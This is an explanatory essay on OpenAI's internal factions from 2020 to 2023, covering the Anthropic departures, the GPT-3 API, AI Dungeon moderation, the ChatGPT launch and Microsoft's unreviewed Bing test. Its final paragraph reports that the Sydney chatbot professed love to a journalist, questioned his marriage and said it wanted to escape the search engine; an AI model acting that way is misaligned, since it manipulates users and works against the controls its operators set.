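# OpenAI's Applied and Research divisions and its internal factions, 2020 to 2023

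## Three divisions inside OpenAI, and what Hao means by boomers and doomers

OpenAI is an artificial intelligence company in San Francisco whose best-known product is the chatbot ChatGPT. Sam Altman, Elon Musk, Greg Brockman, Ilya Sutskever and several others founded it in 2015 as a nonprofit research laboratory. Its stated mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI) benefits all of humanity. The company defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. Between 2020 and 2023 the laboratory turned into a product company, and its staff disagreed, at times bitterly, about how fast to release and sell what they had built. In November 2023 the board dismissed Altman, by then the chief executive, and took him back within days.

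In *Empire of AI* (2025), a detailed account of those years, the journalist Karen Hao explains much of the conflict as a struggle between "boomers", who expect AGI to bring enormous benefit and want it soon, and "doomers", who fear that it could destroy humanity. This explanation is useful but easy to apply too broadly. OpenAI's people differed in which department they worked for, what they believed about the dangers of AI, and whether they trusted Altman. These differences overlapped, but a person's position on one is often a poor predictor of their position on the others.

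### A company under a nonprofit

Hao told Hendrix (2023), in *The Saga at OpenAI*, that the founders chose the nonprofit form because they believed nobody should develop AI under pressure to make a profit. They also had less idealistic reasons. According to Doria's unofficial chapter-by-chapter summary of *Empire of AI*, the founders wrote to each other about how talking about openness would help them recruit, and acknowledged very early that they might have to back away from openness.

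The kind of research they chose turned out to be extremely expensive, and they could not raise enough money through a charity. So in 2019 they set up a "capped-profit" company, which limits what investors can earn, under the nonprofit. Altman became chief executive that year and raised $1 billion from Microsoft, according to *Inside OpenAI's crisis over the future of artificial intelligence*, a New York Times account reprinted in the Honolulu Star-Advertiser. The nonprofit's directors kept control of the company and could dismiss its chief executive.

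This arrangement attracted people with different ideas of what they were joining. Hao told Hendrix that some came to build and sell products, much as they might have at any Silicon Valley company. Others came because they believed the nonprofit could, if necessary, "slam the brakes on the commercialization".

### Applied, Research and the safety teams

OpenAI created its Applied division around the time it was training GPT-3, the large language model it released in 2020. Mira Murati ran the division, and her staff built an API (an interface that lets outside developers send requests to a model and pay for the answers) and worked out a commercial strategy. In Doria's summary, everyone outside Applied effectively became Research. Sutskever was chief scientist. Dario Amodei was vice-president of research until the end of 2020, and his sister Daniela was vice-president of safety and policy, according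 to Fortune (2025).

"Safety" covered several jobs at OpenAI. Trust-and-safety staff dealt with customers who abused its existing products. The alignment team tried to make models act as their developers and users intend, which in practice meant getting them to follow instructions, avoid toxic language and stop inventing facts. A growing number of people on that team also worried that a future AI might threaten human existence. In 2023 OpenAI formed a separate team, called superalignment, to work on this long-term problem under Sutskever and Jan Leike. Palazzolo, a reporter at The Information, said the team was meant to act as a check on the OpenAI researchers who were developing the AI.

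Worries about misuse and worries about the long term could lead to the same decision. In 2019 Dario Amodei and his colleague Jack Clark argued against releasing the full version of GPT-2, an earlier language model. They thought spammers and propagandists might use it, and they also wanted to establish a habit of restraint before models became much stronger. Someone worried only about spam could support that decision without having any opinion on human extinction, so being on a safety team is weak evidence that a person was a doomer.

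### Two camps and three clans

In a 2025 Democracy Now! interview, *Karen Hao on How AI Colonialism Is Threatening the World*, Hao defined boomers as people who think AGI will bring utopia and doomers as people who think it will destroy humanity. She said the two camps clashed over how quickly to build and release the technology. But she puts as much weight on what they share. Both believe that AGI is possible and will come soon, and each concludes that it should be the one to control AGI.

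She calls this outlook "quasi-religious". She argues that scientists have no agreed account of human intelligence, and so no good way to tell whether a machine has matched it. She also asked boomers and doomers exactly how utopia or catastrophe would come about, and found that they could not explain it. In Democracy Now!'s *Journalist Karen Hao on Sam Altman, OpenAI & the "Quasi-Religious" Push*, a version of the interview rebroadcast in July 2026, she recalls a wide-eyed researcher telling her that after AGI "everything becomes perfect".

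Reviewers who admired the reporting objected to this part of the book. Transformer's *Book Review* points out that most definitions of AGI, including OpenAI's, rest on what a system can do in the world, so the idea makes sense without a theory of intelligence. Tom Johnson, in I'd Rather Be Writing's *Book review of 'Empire of AI'*, suspected that Hao does not take the possibility of AGI seriously, and found her picture of the ideological fights somewhat one-sided as a result. The objection is fair, because a reader who accepts "faith" as a settled description will tend to treat the doomers' arguments as symptoms of that faith and not weigh them as reasons. Still, Hao's observation that both camps expected AGI soon helps explain why people frightened of AGI were working at a company that was trying to build it.

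Another problem with the labels is that they tie a forecast (utopia or ruin) to a policy (fast or slow), when people who share a forecast can favor different policies. Doria's summary associates Dario Amodei with the cautious camp, yet he was also a key figure behind GPT-2 and GPT-3, according to The Decoder's report on the work of Keach Hagey, a Wall Street Journal reporter and Altman biographer. In Hao's telling, Amodei came to think that larger language models might be the fastest route to AGI, and that if AGI was coming anyway, OpenAI had to get ahead to win time for safety work. So he combined a doomer's fears with a boomer's timetable for building models, though he was much more reluctant to release them.

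Hao reports that OpenAI had three "clans" before the Amodeis and several colleagues left to found Anthropic. Exploratory Research wanted to extend what models could do. Safety, the Amodeis' clan, wanted to move cautiously and concentrate on misalignment and extreme risks. Startup wanted products and momentum. Altman said OpenAI needed all three. In a vision memo of late 2019, he wrote that OpenAI had to be number one in technical results, computing power, money and "preparation", which included safety and security.

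The three clans describe OpenAI in 2020 better than the two camps do. A scientist in Exploratory Research might have had no interest in customers and no fear of extinction, and calling that scientist a "boomer" would group them with product managers. The clans also only partly matched the departments. Startup corresponded fairly well to Applied, but Exploratory Research and Safety both ended up in Research, where colleagues could disagree about most things.

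### Sutskever, Murati and Altman

Employees' beliefs matched their departments to some extent. Fortune (2024) reported that hundreds of new employees joined after the release of ChatGPT at the end of 2022, often from product, sales and marketing, whereas earlier staff had come from AI research or safety circles. People who sell a product are presumably more likely to want it launched. But three of the central figures of November 2023 do not fit this pattern.

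Sutskever, the company's chief scientist, had spent most of his time making models more capable, but by the summer of 2023 he was giving half of it to safety. Slashdot's *Is the Altruistic OpenAI Gone?* quotes at length from a May 2025 Atlantic article adapted from Hao's book. According to the article, people around Sutskever saw him "as both boomer and doomer", more excited and more afraid than ever. He told new researchers that OpenAI would build a bunker to protect its core scientists before it released AGI. He had also lost faith in Altman, for reasons that combined a boomer's concerns with a doomer's. He felt that Altman's behaviour was slowing down research and ruining the chance of sound decisions about safety.

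Murati had built the commercial division, so anyone going by department would put her with the boomers and on Altman's side. Yet by 2023, when she was chief technology officer, she was telling staff that she did not feel comfortable with Altman leading OpenAI to AGI, according to Fortune. In Hagey's account, as Transformer relays it, Murati and Sutskever set the dismissal in motion, and the independent directors did not. Murati's complaint was about "toxic" management: Altman would say whatever got people to do what he wanted and, if that failed, undermine them. One can hold that view of a chief executive without any opinion about utopia or extinction. (Both Murati and Sutskever later signed the staff letter demanding Altman's return, as *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, a summary of Hagey's reporting, notes. A signature on that letter is poor evidence of trust.)

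Altman is the hardest to place by belief. The New York Times account puts him among those who cared most about the technology's potential benefits, opposite Musk. But boomers told Hao that Altman was a boomer, and doomers told her he was a doomer. In Scientific American's interview *OpenAI's Secrets are Revealed in Empire of AI*, she said it was really hard to tell whether he believed any of it or had merely found such beliefs politically useful. If each camp had thought Altman was an ally, anyone who discovered what he was telling the other side had a reason to distrust him, whatever they thought about AGI.

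### How far to rely on Hao

*The True Threat of OpenAI* (Deck, 2025) reports that Hao interviewed more than 90 current and former OpenAI executives and employees and also used company memos and Slack messages. PPC Land reports over 150 interviews with OpenAI people, which is consistent with Deck's figure if many of them spoke to her more than once.

She leaves many of these people unnamed. For the bunker story, a researcher who was in the room supplied the exchange, and two more sources confirmed that Sutskever often talked about a bunker. She names Geoffrey Hinton, who supervised Sutskever's doctorate, as a source for Sutskever's belief that AGI was imminent. Her account of Sutskever's feelings about Altman has weaker support because it relies on unnamed "sources familiar with his thinking". Readers cannot tell whether these sources worked in Applied or Research, or had already fallen out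 with Altman, which matters a great deal in a history of factions.

Many of the employees who chose to talk to Hao were also probably readier than most to find fault with OpenAI. She had published a critical profile of the company in 2020, after which it refused to speak to her for three years. She told Democracy Now! that many employees wanted to talk to her for the book because they had liked that profile. OpenAI did little to balance their accounts. Its communications team withdrew an invitation to interview employees at the San Francisco headquarters, Deck writes, and Hao told Big Think that shortly before publication Altman recommended the two books in which he had taken part.

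Hagey did interview Altman, and Transformer's reviewer found that Hao corroborates virtually everything in Hagey's book. Both reporters drew on the same small circle of executives and directors, so their agreement is not independent confirmation. But it makes it harder to attribute Hao's portrait of Altman to her poor relations with the company.

Hao made one large error, in a chapter on the environment. She wrote that a data centre Google had proposed near Santiago, Chile, could require "more than one thousand times" the water that the local population consumed (quoted in Undark, 2025). The writer Andy Masley challenged the number, and Hao confirmed that it was wrong. Hao (2025) explained that a Chilean government document had labelled cubic metres as litres, which understated the residents' use by a factor of 1,000. With the right units, the data centre could use 5.33 billion litres a year,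 compared with 5.10 billion for the roughly 88,000 residents of Cerrillos, a ratio of about 1.05. Masley puts the ratio at 0.22 in *Empire of AI is wildly misleading about AI water use*. Hao's figure is the maximum that Google could draw, and she did not discount it because any particular discount would be speculation.

The mistake has limited consequences for the chapters on OpenAI, which rest mainly on interviews and internal messages. A mislabelled unit in a Chilean document is no reason to think that Hao misquoted anyone. But she accepted as fair the criticism that a sense-check would have caught the error, and the startling number she published suited the book's argument. Johnson felt that once Hao had conceived her comparison between AI companies and empires, she began arranging details to strengthen it. Her account of the office politics carries the same risk. It seems reasonable to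 rely on her for events and remarks that a document or several people support, and to be slower to accept her explanation of what the quarrels were about.

### From the 2023 article to the 2025 book

Hao's explanation of the dismissal has also changed. On 19 November 2023, two days after it happened, she and Charlie Warzel published "Inside the Chaos at OpenAI" in The Atlantic, based on interviews with ten current and former employees. They presented the dismissal as the culmination of a power struggle between two ideological extremes at the company, one eager to commercialise quickly and the other afraid of existential risk. The next day, the software developer Simon Willison (2023) wrote that the article strongly supported the theory that the firing resulted from disagreements over safety and how quickly to bring products to market.

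Yet when Hendrix asked on 22 November whether it was still unclear why the board had fired Altman, Hao replied that they had "absolutely no idea". She did not know whether Sutskever had started the move or only delivered the message. But she was already explaining the firing as a conflict between two factions, before she had good evidence of the directors' reasons. In her account, enthusiasts for the for-profit company were on one side, with Altman and Brockman, and believers in the nonprofit's controlling role were on the other, with Sutskever increasingly sharing their fears.

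By 2025 Hao had about nine times as many sources inside OpenAI, and she now placed Sutskever in both camps. In 2023 she had sorted people largely by whether the business or the nonprofit had drawn them to OpenAI, but now she sorted them by what they expected AGI to do. She also reported that the directors had found Altman less than forthcoming on a range of issues, including a breach of the procedures of the Deployment Safety Board, a joint OpenAI and Microsoft body that reviewed models before release.

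Hao still used the factions to explain Altman's dismissal when she spoke to Democracy Now! in June 2025. She began with boomers and doomers fighting over OpenAI's future, then described a loss of trust over where Altman stood, a board that was "more doomer-leaning", and inconsistencies in what he had told the directors, including about who owned entities that were supposed to belong to OpenAI. Hao tells this as one story, but it contains separate causes. Directors might dismiss a chief executive who misled them about ownership even if they had no fear of AI, and convinced doomers might keep one they found honest.

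## The GPT-3 API and the departures that led to Anthropic

OpenAI launched its first commercial product on 11 June 2020, an API through which other companies could use GPT-3 (OpenAI, 2020). Developers sent the model text and received a continuation, which they could steer by including a few examples of the output they wanted. The model stayed on OpenAI's servers, so customers could use it only for as long as OpenAI allowed.

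OpenAI's API began as a free two-month private beta, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI to sell its headline-grabbing text generator as an API* (2020). Early users included Reddit, the study app Quizlet and researchers at the Middlebury Institute. OpenAI had received tens of thousands of applications for the API by 22 September, when it announced that it had agreed to license GPT-3 to Microsoft for Microsoft's own products (OpenAI, 2020).

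Brockman, Murati and their colleague Peter Welinder signed the launch post. In a Q&A last updated that September, OpenAI gave three reasons for selling access instead of publishing the model. The revenue would help pay for research, safety and policy work. GPT-3 was so expensive to run that only larger companies could have made much use of a published copy. And OpenAI could respond to misuse, which is very hard to do once anyone can download a model. The company promised to cut off customers who used GPT-3 for harassment, spam, radicalisation or astroturfing (faking a grassroots campaign). Staff reviewed each application before it went live, asking who would use it, how open-ended it was and how the developer planned to deal with abuse.

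### The case for selling a model to make it safer

Together, these reasons form an argument that commercial release is itself a safety measure. A laboratory that wants AGI to go well needs a lot of money, and customers can supply it. If the laboratory keeps the model on its own servers, it can monitor how people use it and stop misuse. Real use will also expose faults that nobody predicted, which helps the laboratory prepare for stronger models.

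The first step is questionable because the revenue was to pay for research as well as safety, and much of OpenAI's research made models more capable. Paying customers also expect a better model next year, which gives the laboratory a reason to release one. But GPT-3 alone cost tens of millions of dollars, according to *The Making of Dario Amodei*, a July 2025 profile in Big Technology. A laboratory without that kind of money could only have studied the safety of much weaker systems.

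Controlled access is better than no control, but it works only if somebody notices misuse. A review before launch covers what a developer intends, but the developer's users may do something else.

OpenAI did not strictly need to sell anything to learn from how people used its models. It could have expanded its separate access programme for academics, which had very few participants. But researchers mostly test for problems they already suspect, whereas customers run into others by accident. This is probably OpenAI's strongest premise, although it means that some of the public will encounter faults before the company can fix them.

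Even if all of this is right, release might still do more harm than good by drawing competitors into a race that leaves everyone less time for precautions. People who worry about AI safety call this "acceleration risk." The online forum post *How should OpenAI communicate about the commercial performances of the GPT-3 API?* raised this worry about GPT-3 and suggested that a visible commercial success would encourage rivals to invest sooner in large models. OpenAI could not remove this risk by cutting off customers who sent spam, because other companies would still know that people would pay for such a model.

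It is hard to say how much the API added to the race. OpenAI had published its GPT-3 research in May 2020, so rivals already knew that a much larger model worked much better. They learned about demand from the API. Someone who thought it more dangerous for rivals to learn about demand than about the benefits of scale could consistently want to build large models quickly and release them slowly. According to Hao's chapter *Gods and Demons* (2025), from *Empire of AI*, that was Dario Amodei's position.

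### Microsoft and money

Hao calls the departure of the Amodeis and their colleagues "The Divorce". She writes that they fundamentally disagreed with Altman and other executives about how seriously to take the possibility that AI would devastate civilisation. They had also come to distrust Altman because he had not been open with them about what he had promised Microsoft in the 2019 deal. He tended to tell people whatever would win their agreement, and they discovered too late that he had misled them. According to *Gods and Demons*, Amodei regarded this as "alarming, immoral behavior that could jeopardize the fate of humanity".

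OpenAI's promises to Microsoft could alarm even someone who had no objection to Microsoft's money, because a laboratory that owes a partner access to its models has less freedom to hold one back if it turns out to be dangerous. *Anthropic AI*, a page of research notes by Matuschak, quotes a press report that also connects the split with Microsoft. In the report, two people familiar with the split said it followed differences over OpenAI's direction after the investment.

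In the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Dario Amodei*, from November 2024, Amodei said it was false that his group left because they disliked the Microsoft deal, though there had been much discussion of exactly how to do it. He also denied that they left over commercialisation, saying that his team had built GPT-3 and that "I was involved in commercialization." His concern was how to commercialise cautiously and honestly, and how to make safety more than "something we say because it helps with recruiting". This emphasis on honesty brings his account closer to Hao's, in which he objected to Altman's lack of candour about the deal.

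Anthropic's later business supports the denial, because people who objected in principle to selling access to models would be unlikely to have built a company that does so. By July 2025, Anthropic's revenue was running at nearly $4.5 billion a year, and Amodei told Big Technology that most of it came from selling access to models through an API.

But they may well have objected to how much OpenAI emphasized selling. During his final weeks there, Amodei wrote a long memo that divided AI companies into "market" companies, which try to improve the world by selling products, and "public-good" companies, which do safety research and deal with the dangers and opportunities of AGI. He wrote that the ideal mix was 75% public good and 25% market. Hagey's March 2026 Wall Street Journal article, *The Decadelong Feud Shaping the Future of AI*, describes the memo and reports that Amodei counted OpenAI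 as a market company.

On 29 December, OpenAI (2020) announced that Amodei and "a handful" of colleagues were leaving to start a project that would probably focus "less on product development and more on research". Altman said he hoped to collaborate with them for years to come. The post did not mention a quarrel, as one would expect of a farewell notice. It also announced that Murati, who had led the API launch, would become senior vice-president of research, product and partnerships, and Altman described safety as a key part of her role. Her appointment would not have reassured anyone who had wanted Research to restrain Applied.

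### Who would run research

Both sides wanted to build larger models. OpenAI gave Amodei 50–60% of its computing power for GPT-3, Big Technology reports. In Fortune's *Anthropic's CEO says why he quit his job at OpenAI* (2023), he recalled that his group had believed more strongly than most of their colleagues that models would keep improving with more computing power. They also believed that scaling alone would not give models the right values, so models would need alignment work too.

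Hao writes that several things behind OpenAI's commercial success began as safety projects, including the study of scaling laws (how performance improves with size, data and computing power) and reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers. Many doomers felt that Altman had co-opted their work. That complaint is understandable for human feedback but harder to justify for GPT-3, because its builders set out to make a far more capable model, which is naturally a more valuable product.

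Training GPT-3 did not give Amodei the final say over when OpenAI released models, how it deployed them, whom it hired and fired, or how it presented itself publicly. Hagey's reporting suggests that he and Brockman had been fighting about authority for years.

Brockman and Amodei's early disagreements were partly about policy. In 2016, before Amodei joined OpenAI, Brockman argued that AI developers should tell all 300 million Americans what was coming. Amodei thought they should tell the government first. In 2017 Brockman suggested raising money by selling AGI to governments, specifically the nuclear powers on the UN Security Council. Amodei thought this was close to treason and considered quitting. These were real disagreements about safety, but not simply between an optimist and a pessimist. Brockman had become interested in effective altruism, a movement that took AI's dangers seriously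 early on, through Holden Karnofsky, who later married Daniela Amodei and sat on OpenAI's board.

Other disputes were over firings and leadership. Musk, then OpenAI's main funder, demanded a list of what each employee had contributed, which Brockman and Sutskever had to draw up. Between 10% and 20% of the 60 employees then lost their jobs. Amodei thought the firings were needlessly cruel. After Musk left in early 2018, Amodei agreed to stay on the condition that Brockman and Sutskever would not be in charge, and Altman promised they would not be. Amodei then learned that Altman had told the two men they could fire him if he did a bad job.

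The work on language models made relations worse. Brockman wanted to join it, and Dario Amodei wanted to keep him out. Daniela Amodei, who co-led the project with the researcher Alec Radford, offered to step down rather than admit Brockman, and Altman and Brockman eventually gave in. There were also fights over credit. In 2018 Brockman asked Dario Amodei to check a fact on a slide, and Amodei was angry to learn that the slides were for a meeting with Barack Obama that he hadn't been invited to. When Altman made Amodei vice-president of research the following year, Altman emailed the board that Amodei would get the same publicity as Brockman and Sutskever. In return, Amodei had agreed "not to denigrate projects he doesn't believe in".

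The email is useful because it dates from November 2019, before anyone had a rival company to promote. Much of the rest depends on what people at the two companies told Hagey years later. She reports that when Altman went to Amodei's house in late 2020 to persuade him to stay, Amodei said he would stay only if he reported directly to the board, and that he could not work with Brockman.

Sutskever described tougher terms in a 2023 memo to OpenAI's independent directors. Lawyers questioned him about the memo under oath in October 2025, in Musk's lawsuit against Altman. One read out a passage in which he complained that Altman took no firm position when Amodei wanted to run all of OpenAI's research and have Brockman fired. Sutskever testified that he did not know the conditions precisely, but his overall sense was that they were unfair and Altman should have rejected them outright.

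Sutskever's account is weaker evidence than sworn testimony usually is, because he admitted that his knowledge was imprecise and he was not neutral. He had led research jointly with Amodei and would presumably have lost authority if Amodei had run all of it. The relevant section of his memo was headed "Dario versus Greg, Ilya". Still, he and Hagey's sources agree that Amodei wanted more power and wanted Brockman out of his way. Although Sutskever and Amodei were on opposite sides, they made similar complaints about Altman, who was supposed to settle the dispute. Sutskever blamed him for neither accepting nor refusing what Amodei wanted, and Amodei had blamed him for making incompatible promises.

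### Safety, control or trust

Big Technology reports that some people at OpenAI thought Amodei was using safety to take control of the company. This is difficult to prove or disprove, because someone sincerely worried that a model might become dangerous, and who distrusted the people deciding whether to release it, would also have good reason to want control of those decisions. Jack Clark, who left with Amodei, said that they had spent half their time at OpenAI trying to convince other people of their views.

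Amodei's public explanations have become more personal over time. In 2023 he spoke of a group of people who shared two beliefs and trusted each other. In 2025 he told Big Technology that anyone working for a leader who was insincere or dishonest was "just contributing to something bad". In Business Today's *Why argue with someone when you don't have* (2026), he asks why you would argue with people whose vision you do not share and whom you do not trust. By then he had a commercial reason to say so, because Anthropic was presenting itself as the "healthy alternative" to its rivals. But the distrust went back years. Hagey describes a meeting around the beginning of 2020 at which Altman accused the Amodeis of plotting against him and named another executive as his source. Daniela Amodei called in the executive, who said she had no idea what Altman was talking about. Altman then denied saying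 it, and the Amodeis started shouting at him.

Hao's factions explain who left better than they explain why the break came when it did. The people who followed Amodei shared an unusual combination of beliefs, that scaling would work and that this was frightening. But Sutskever believed in scaling as firmly as anyone (Amodei credits him with the insight that models "just want to learn"), and in 2020 he was on the other side. The long fight with Brockman and the distrust of Altman would have made it hard for Amodei to stay even if they had all agreed about the risk of extinction. His fear of AI made these problems seem much more serious, because he thought Brockman and Altman might one day be in charge of AGI.

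Nearly a dozen employees left with the Amodeis and founded Anthropic in 2021. They planned to build leading language models, adopt safety practices that would pressure other companies to follow, and publish most of what they learned. The strongest objection to the API also applies to them, because they added another competitor to the race and told investors they could build cutting-edge models at a tenth of the cost. Dario Amodei answers that a company can start a "race to the top" in which rivals copy its good practices. Whether that outweighs the harm of adding a competitor depends on whether rivals adopt the safety practices as eagerly as they build models.

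OpenAI still had researchers worried about AI safety after the departures. Hao writes that effective altruists' funding for AI safety research exceeded $100 million in both 2021 and 2022, and that the growing community sent recruits to both OpenAI's Safety clan and Anthropic.

### AI Dungeon

A few months after the Amodeis left, OpenAI's argument for controlled access faced its first serious test with AI Dungeon, a game made by the company Latitude. Players typed what they wanted to do, and a language model wrote the next part of the story. The game had used an older OpenAI model before switching to GPT-3. It was about as open-ended as an application could be, and OpenAI had warned in its 2020 Q&A that applications that let people generate large amounts of text from any prompt were especially open to misuse.

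In spring 2021 OpenAI found that some players were generating sexual stories about children. Techdirt's *Content Moderation Case Study*, which draws on reporting by Wired, credits a new monitoring system with the discovery. OpenAI asked Latitude to act immediately, and Altman said, "This is not the future for AI that any of us want." Latitude, however, writes in AI Dungeon's *OpenAI and Filters* that it became aware of the stories itself and raised the matter with OpenAI.

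Steven Adler, who led OpenAI's product safety team at the time, supports OpenAI's version. In DT Next's *Moral hazard*, a reprint of his 2025 New York Times essay, he recalls discovering the problem in a prominent customer's text-based role-playing game. He does not name the customer, but the date and details match AI Dungeon. One analysis classed more than 30% of players' conversations as explicitly sexual, with either the player or the model introducing the sexual content.

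OpenAI had power over Latitude, which had no other supplier of language models and feared that OpenAI would shut down its game, AI Dungeon. According to Utah Business' *Latitude Games' AI Dungeon was changing the face of AI-generated content*, Latitude began testing a filter on 26 April without telling its players. The filter blocked many harmless stories, and an automatic system banned some players by mistake. Players grew angrier because moderators read private stories. Community members later found unsuitable material in the data Latitude had used to adapt the model, and Latitude removed it and trained a new version. Latitude then concluded that OpenAI's underlying model also contained such material, so players had been banned for text they had not written.

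In August the two companies agreed on a compromise. When OpenAI's filter flagged a player's request, Latitude would send it to a model of its own instead of blocking the player. This spared people whose stories had been flagged wrongly, and Latitude's own rules still applied. But it also meant that another model could answer a request OpenAI had refused.

The episode supports OpenAI's claims that it could act against misuse and would learn from what customers did. Both would have been harder if it had published GPT-3. But OpenAI acted only after players had been producing the stories for some time, and its demand for a quick remedy led to a bad one.

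Product safety staff had to deal with all this. Adler describes months of debate about user freedom, after which OpenAI prohibited erotic uses of its models altogether. His team worried about players' emotional attachment to chatbots and about how volatile sexual exchanges might affect people with mental health problems.

OpenAI later removed the waiting list for GPT-3, so developers in supported countries could sign up and start experimenting immediately. It said that progress with safeguards, including a free content filter, had made this possible.

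## Release decisions from ChatGPT to GPT-4

OpenAI's staff reviewed applications built on GPT-3 mainly by looking at what each customer planned to do. Stronger models also needed to be reviewed themselves. Microsoft would put these models into its own products, so in 2021 the two companies set up a joint review process under the Deployment Safety Board (DSB).

### How a release got approved

In a paper for the UK's AI Safety Summit, Microsoft (2023) described how it and OpenAI reviewed models. The companies agreed on capability thresholds, and a model that reached one needed a review before its first release or its use in another product. Staff at both companies wrote up how they had identified, measured and reduced the model's risks. Some of their evidence came from adversarial testing, in which people deliberately try to make a model misbehave. For example, OpenAI gave early versions of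 GPT-4 to specialists in chemical, biological and nuclear risks, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *What happened when WMD experts tried to make the GPT-4 AI do bad things* (2023). Microsoft then separately reviewed the product, which could have safeguards that the model alone lacked.

In a deposition that Lopatto (2026) covered for The Verge, Helen Toner, who joined the nonprofit board in 2021, said that making AI models is "more like alchemy than chemistry", which leaves no clear-cut way to test them for safety. She also said the safety board's methods became "somewhat less slapdash" over time.

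Applied built the products, so proposals to release them would normally have come from there. But Evan Morikawa, who managed Applied's engineers from the division's earliest days through the launch of ChatGPT, writes in The Pragmatic Engineer's *How does ChatGPT work?* that its job was "safely bringing OpenAI's research to the world". Someone in Applied who wanted to delay a launch for safety reasons was therefore still doing their job.

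The nonprofit's directors were further from these decisions. David Schizer, a Columbia law professor, testified for Musk in his 2026 trial against OpenAI. He said that a nonprofit's board oversees its officers and employees rather than managing the organisation, and that choosing and evaluating the chief executive is a particularly important part of this (The Mendocino Voice, 2026). On this view, the directors had to know about important products but did not have to approve every one. They depended heavily on Altman for that information.

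### The launch of ChatGPT

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022 as a free "research preview" and said it wanted users' feedback on the model's strengths and weaknesses (OpenAI, 2022). Altman described it that day as an early demo and "very much a research release", according to VentureBeat. One user had already got it to write a story about the health benefits of eating crushed glass.

Few people at OpenAI expected much from the launch of ChatGPT. Hao and Warzel report in a 2023 Atlantic article, quoted by Willison (2023), that many employees who were not directly involved, including some in safety jobs, did not notice the launch. Others bet on how many people would use ChatGPT in its first week, and the highest guess was 100,000. Brockman tweeted that it had reached a million users within five days. Employees put the phrase "low-key research preview" on laptop stickers.

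Several people who worked at OpenAI at the time gave much the same account on the record to Will Douglas Heaven for his MIT Technology Review article, *The inside story of how ChatGPT was built from the people who made it*. Sandhini Agarwal, who worked on policy, told him that OpenAI saw ChatGPT internally as a research preview. It was a more polished version of a two-year-old technology, and the company hoped public feedback would help it fix some of the flaws. The scientist Liam Fedus said, "We didn't want to oversell it as a big fundamental advance." Heaven spoke to people whom OpenAI allowed to speak, while Hao and Warzel relied on anonymous employees, so the agreement between their accounts is good evidence that expectations were low.

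The accounts agree less about the motive. Briefly's *The World Still Hasn't Made Sense of ChatGPT*, an extract from an article published on the launch's third anniversary, says that OpenAI told staff not to present ChatGPT as a product launch. Some employees worried that the company was rushing out something unfinished. Altman went ahead because he hoped to beat a competitor to market and wanted to see how ordinary people would use the technology. Agarwal's account matches the second motive but omits the first, as one might expect in an interview that OpenAI had arranged or at least permitted. Altman could easily have had both motives, since OpenAI's policy of releasing models in steps had always served its business as well as its research.

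"Research preview" was an honest description of what many of the staff thought they were releasing, but the label also made it easy to treat the launch as a minor event that needed little discussion. The DSB's thresholds would not necessarily have helped, because they were based on what a model could do, and ChatGPT's model was not much more capable than those OpenAI already sold. ChatGPT differed in that anyone could use it without paying or writing code.

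After the launch, OpenAI was "scrambling to catch up", in Heaven's words. Morikawa's engineers in Applied had to keep a free demo running for far more people than anyone had planned. The small trust-and-safety staff fared worse. The Atlantic reports that managers moved some of them from other kinds of abuse to a new problem, and that some struggled with their mental health as the strain grew. Communication was also poor. A small team with far too many users would have had these problems at any company, whatever its staff believed about AGI.

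### What the board knew about ChatGPT

Shivon Zilis, a director at the time, testified in May 2026 that the board "voiced extreme concern" about the release of ChatGPT "without any semblance of board communication" (Khaleej Times, *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos,' distrust among top executives*, 2026). The Verge reported that the subject came up at a board meeting.

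Zilis was hardly a neutral witness in Musk's lawsuit. She works for his company Neuralink and is the mother of four of his children. But Toner says the same thing. "We learned about ChatGPT on Twitter," she said on a podcast in 2024, as Hetzner (2024), in *Former OpenAI board member reveals why Sam Altman was fired in bombshell interview*, reports. She repeated this under oath, according to the Daily Journal, and Lopatto notes that she had seen screenshots there. Toner voted to dismiss Altman and has that decision to defend, but she told this story two years before the trial, and it has not changed. (Altman and Sutskever were directors themselves, so "we" presumably means those who did not work at OpenAI.)

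Zilis recalls a mood of extreme concern, whereas Toner says she was not surprised, because she was used to the board not being very informed. Toner concluded that Altman "was not motivated to help the board perform the oversight role".

Altman has a fair excuse for not telling the directors about ChatGPT before its release in November 2022. If the highest bet among his staff was 100,000 users, he may not have thought a free demo was worth a message to the board. He could not use that excuse again after the directors objected, because he then knew they wanted to hear about releases. He also had good reason to be careful about what he told them next.

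### Microsoft's test in India

OpenAI shared its next model with Microsoft in the summer of 2022, and Microsoft began working out how to use it in its search engine, Bing. Windows Central's *Microsoft rolled out its deranged Bing Chat AI in India 4 months ago* reports that Microsoft was publicly testing a chatbot code-named Sydney in India that November, and that users had already complained about it.

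According to *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, Hagey reports that Microsoft tested GPT-4 in India without the DSB's approval and that Altman did not tell the directors. The blogger Zvi identifies the system as Sydney in *OpenAI #12*, a commentary on Hagey's article.

Microsoft has disputed parts of this. In early 2023 a spokesperson told Semafor that the company had begun testing a chat feature in India in late 2020, using "earlier models". That is probably true, but it does not show which model people in India were using two years later. In June 2024 Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI governance researcher, told the New York Times that some staff believed Microsoft had put a new GPT-4 model into Bing before testing it properly. Microsoft denied it, as Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* (2024) noted. Hagey's later account is more specific than Kokotajlo's, and Hao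 also reports a breach of the DSB's procedures, so it seems more likely than not that the test happened without a prior review. Microsoft's statement to the British government that GPT-4 went through the DSB does not contradict this, because the review could have come after the test.

Most of the blame for skipping the review belongs to Microsoft, which ran the test and had helped to design the review process. Altman's share depends on what he knew beforehand. In Zvi's version he "allowed" Microsoft to go ahead, which would make him responsible for the breach itself. The summary of Hagey's book faults him only for failing to report it. This milder version has some support from a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had warned Microsoft about building an early model into Bing Chat because of "inaccurate or bizarre" responses, according to Digital Trends' *Microsoft may have ignored warnings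 about Bing Chat's unhinged responses*. OpenAI is less likely to have approved an unreviewed test if it was urging caution, though the warning may have concerned the later launch. Either way, Altman should have told the directors once he knew.

Sydney, the chatbot in Microsoft's search engine, was embarrassing and sometimes unpleasant, but the danger to the public was small because a rude chatbot in a search engine cannot do very much. Users in India seem to have encountered its hostility months before anyone else, according to Fortune (2023). In February 2023, Sydney told the New York Times columnist Kevin Roose that it loved him, that he was not happily married and that it wanted to escape the search engine. Microsoft then limited conversations to five turns.

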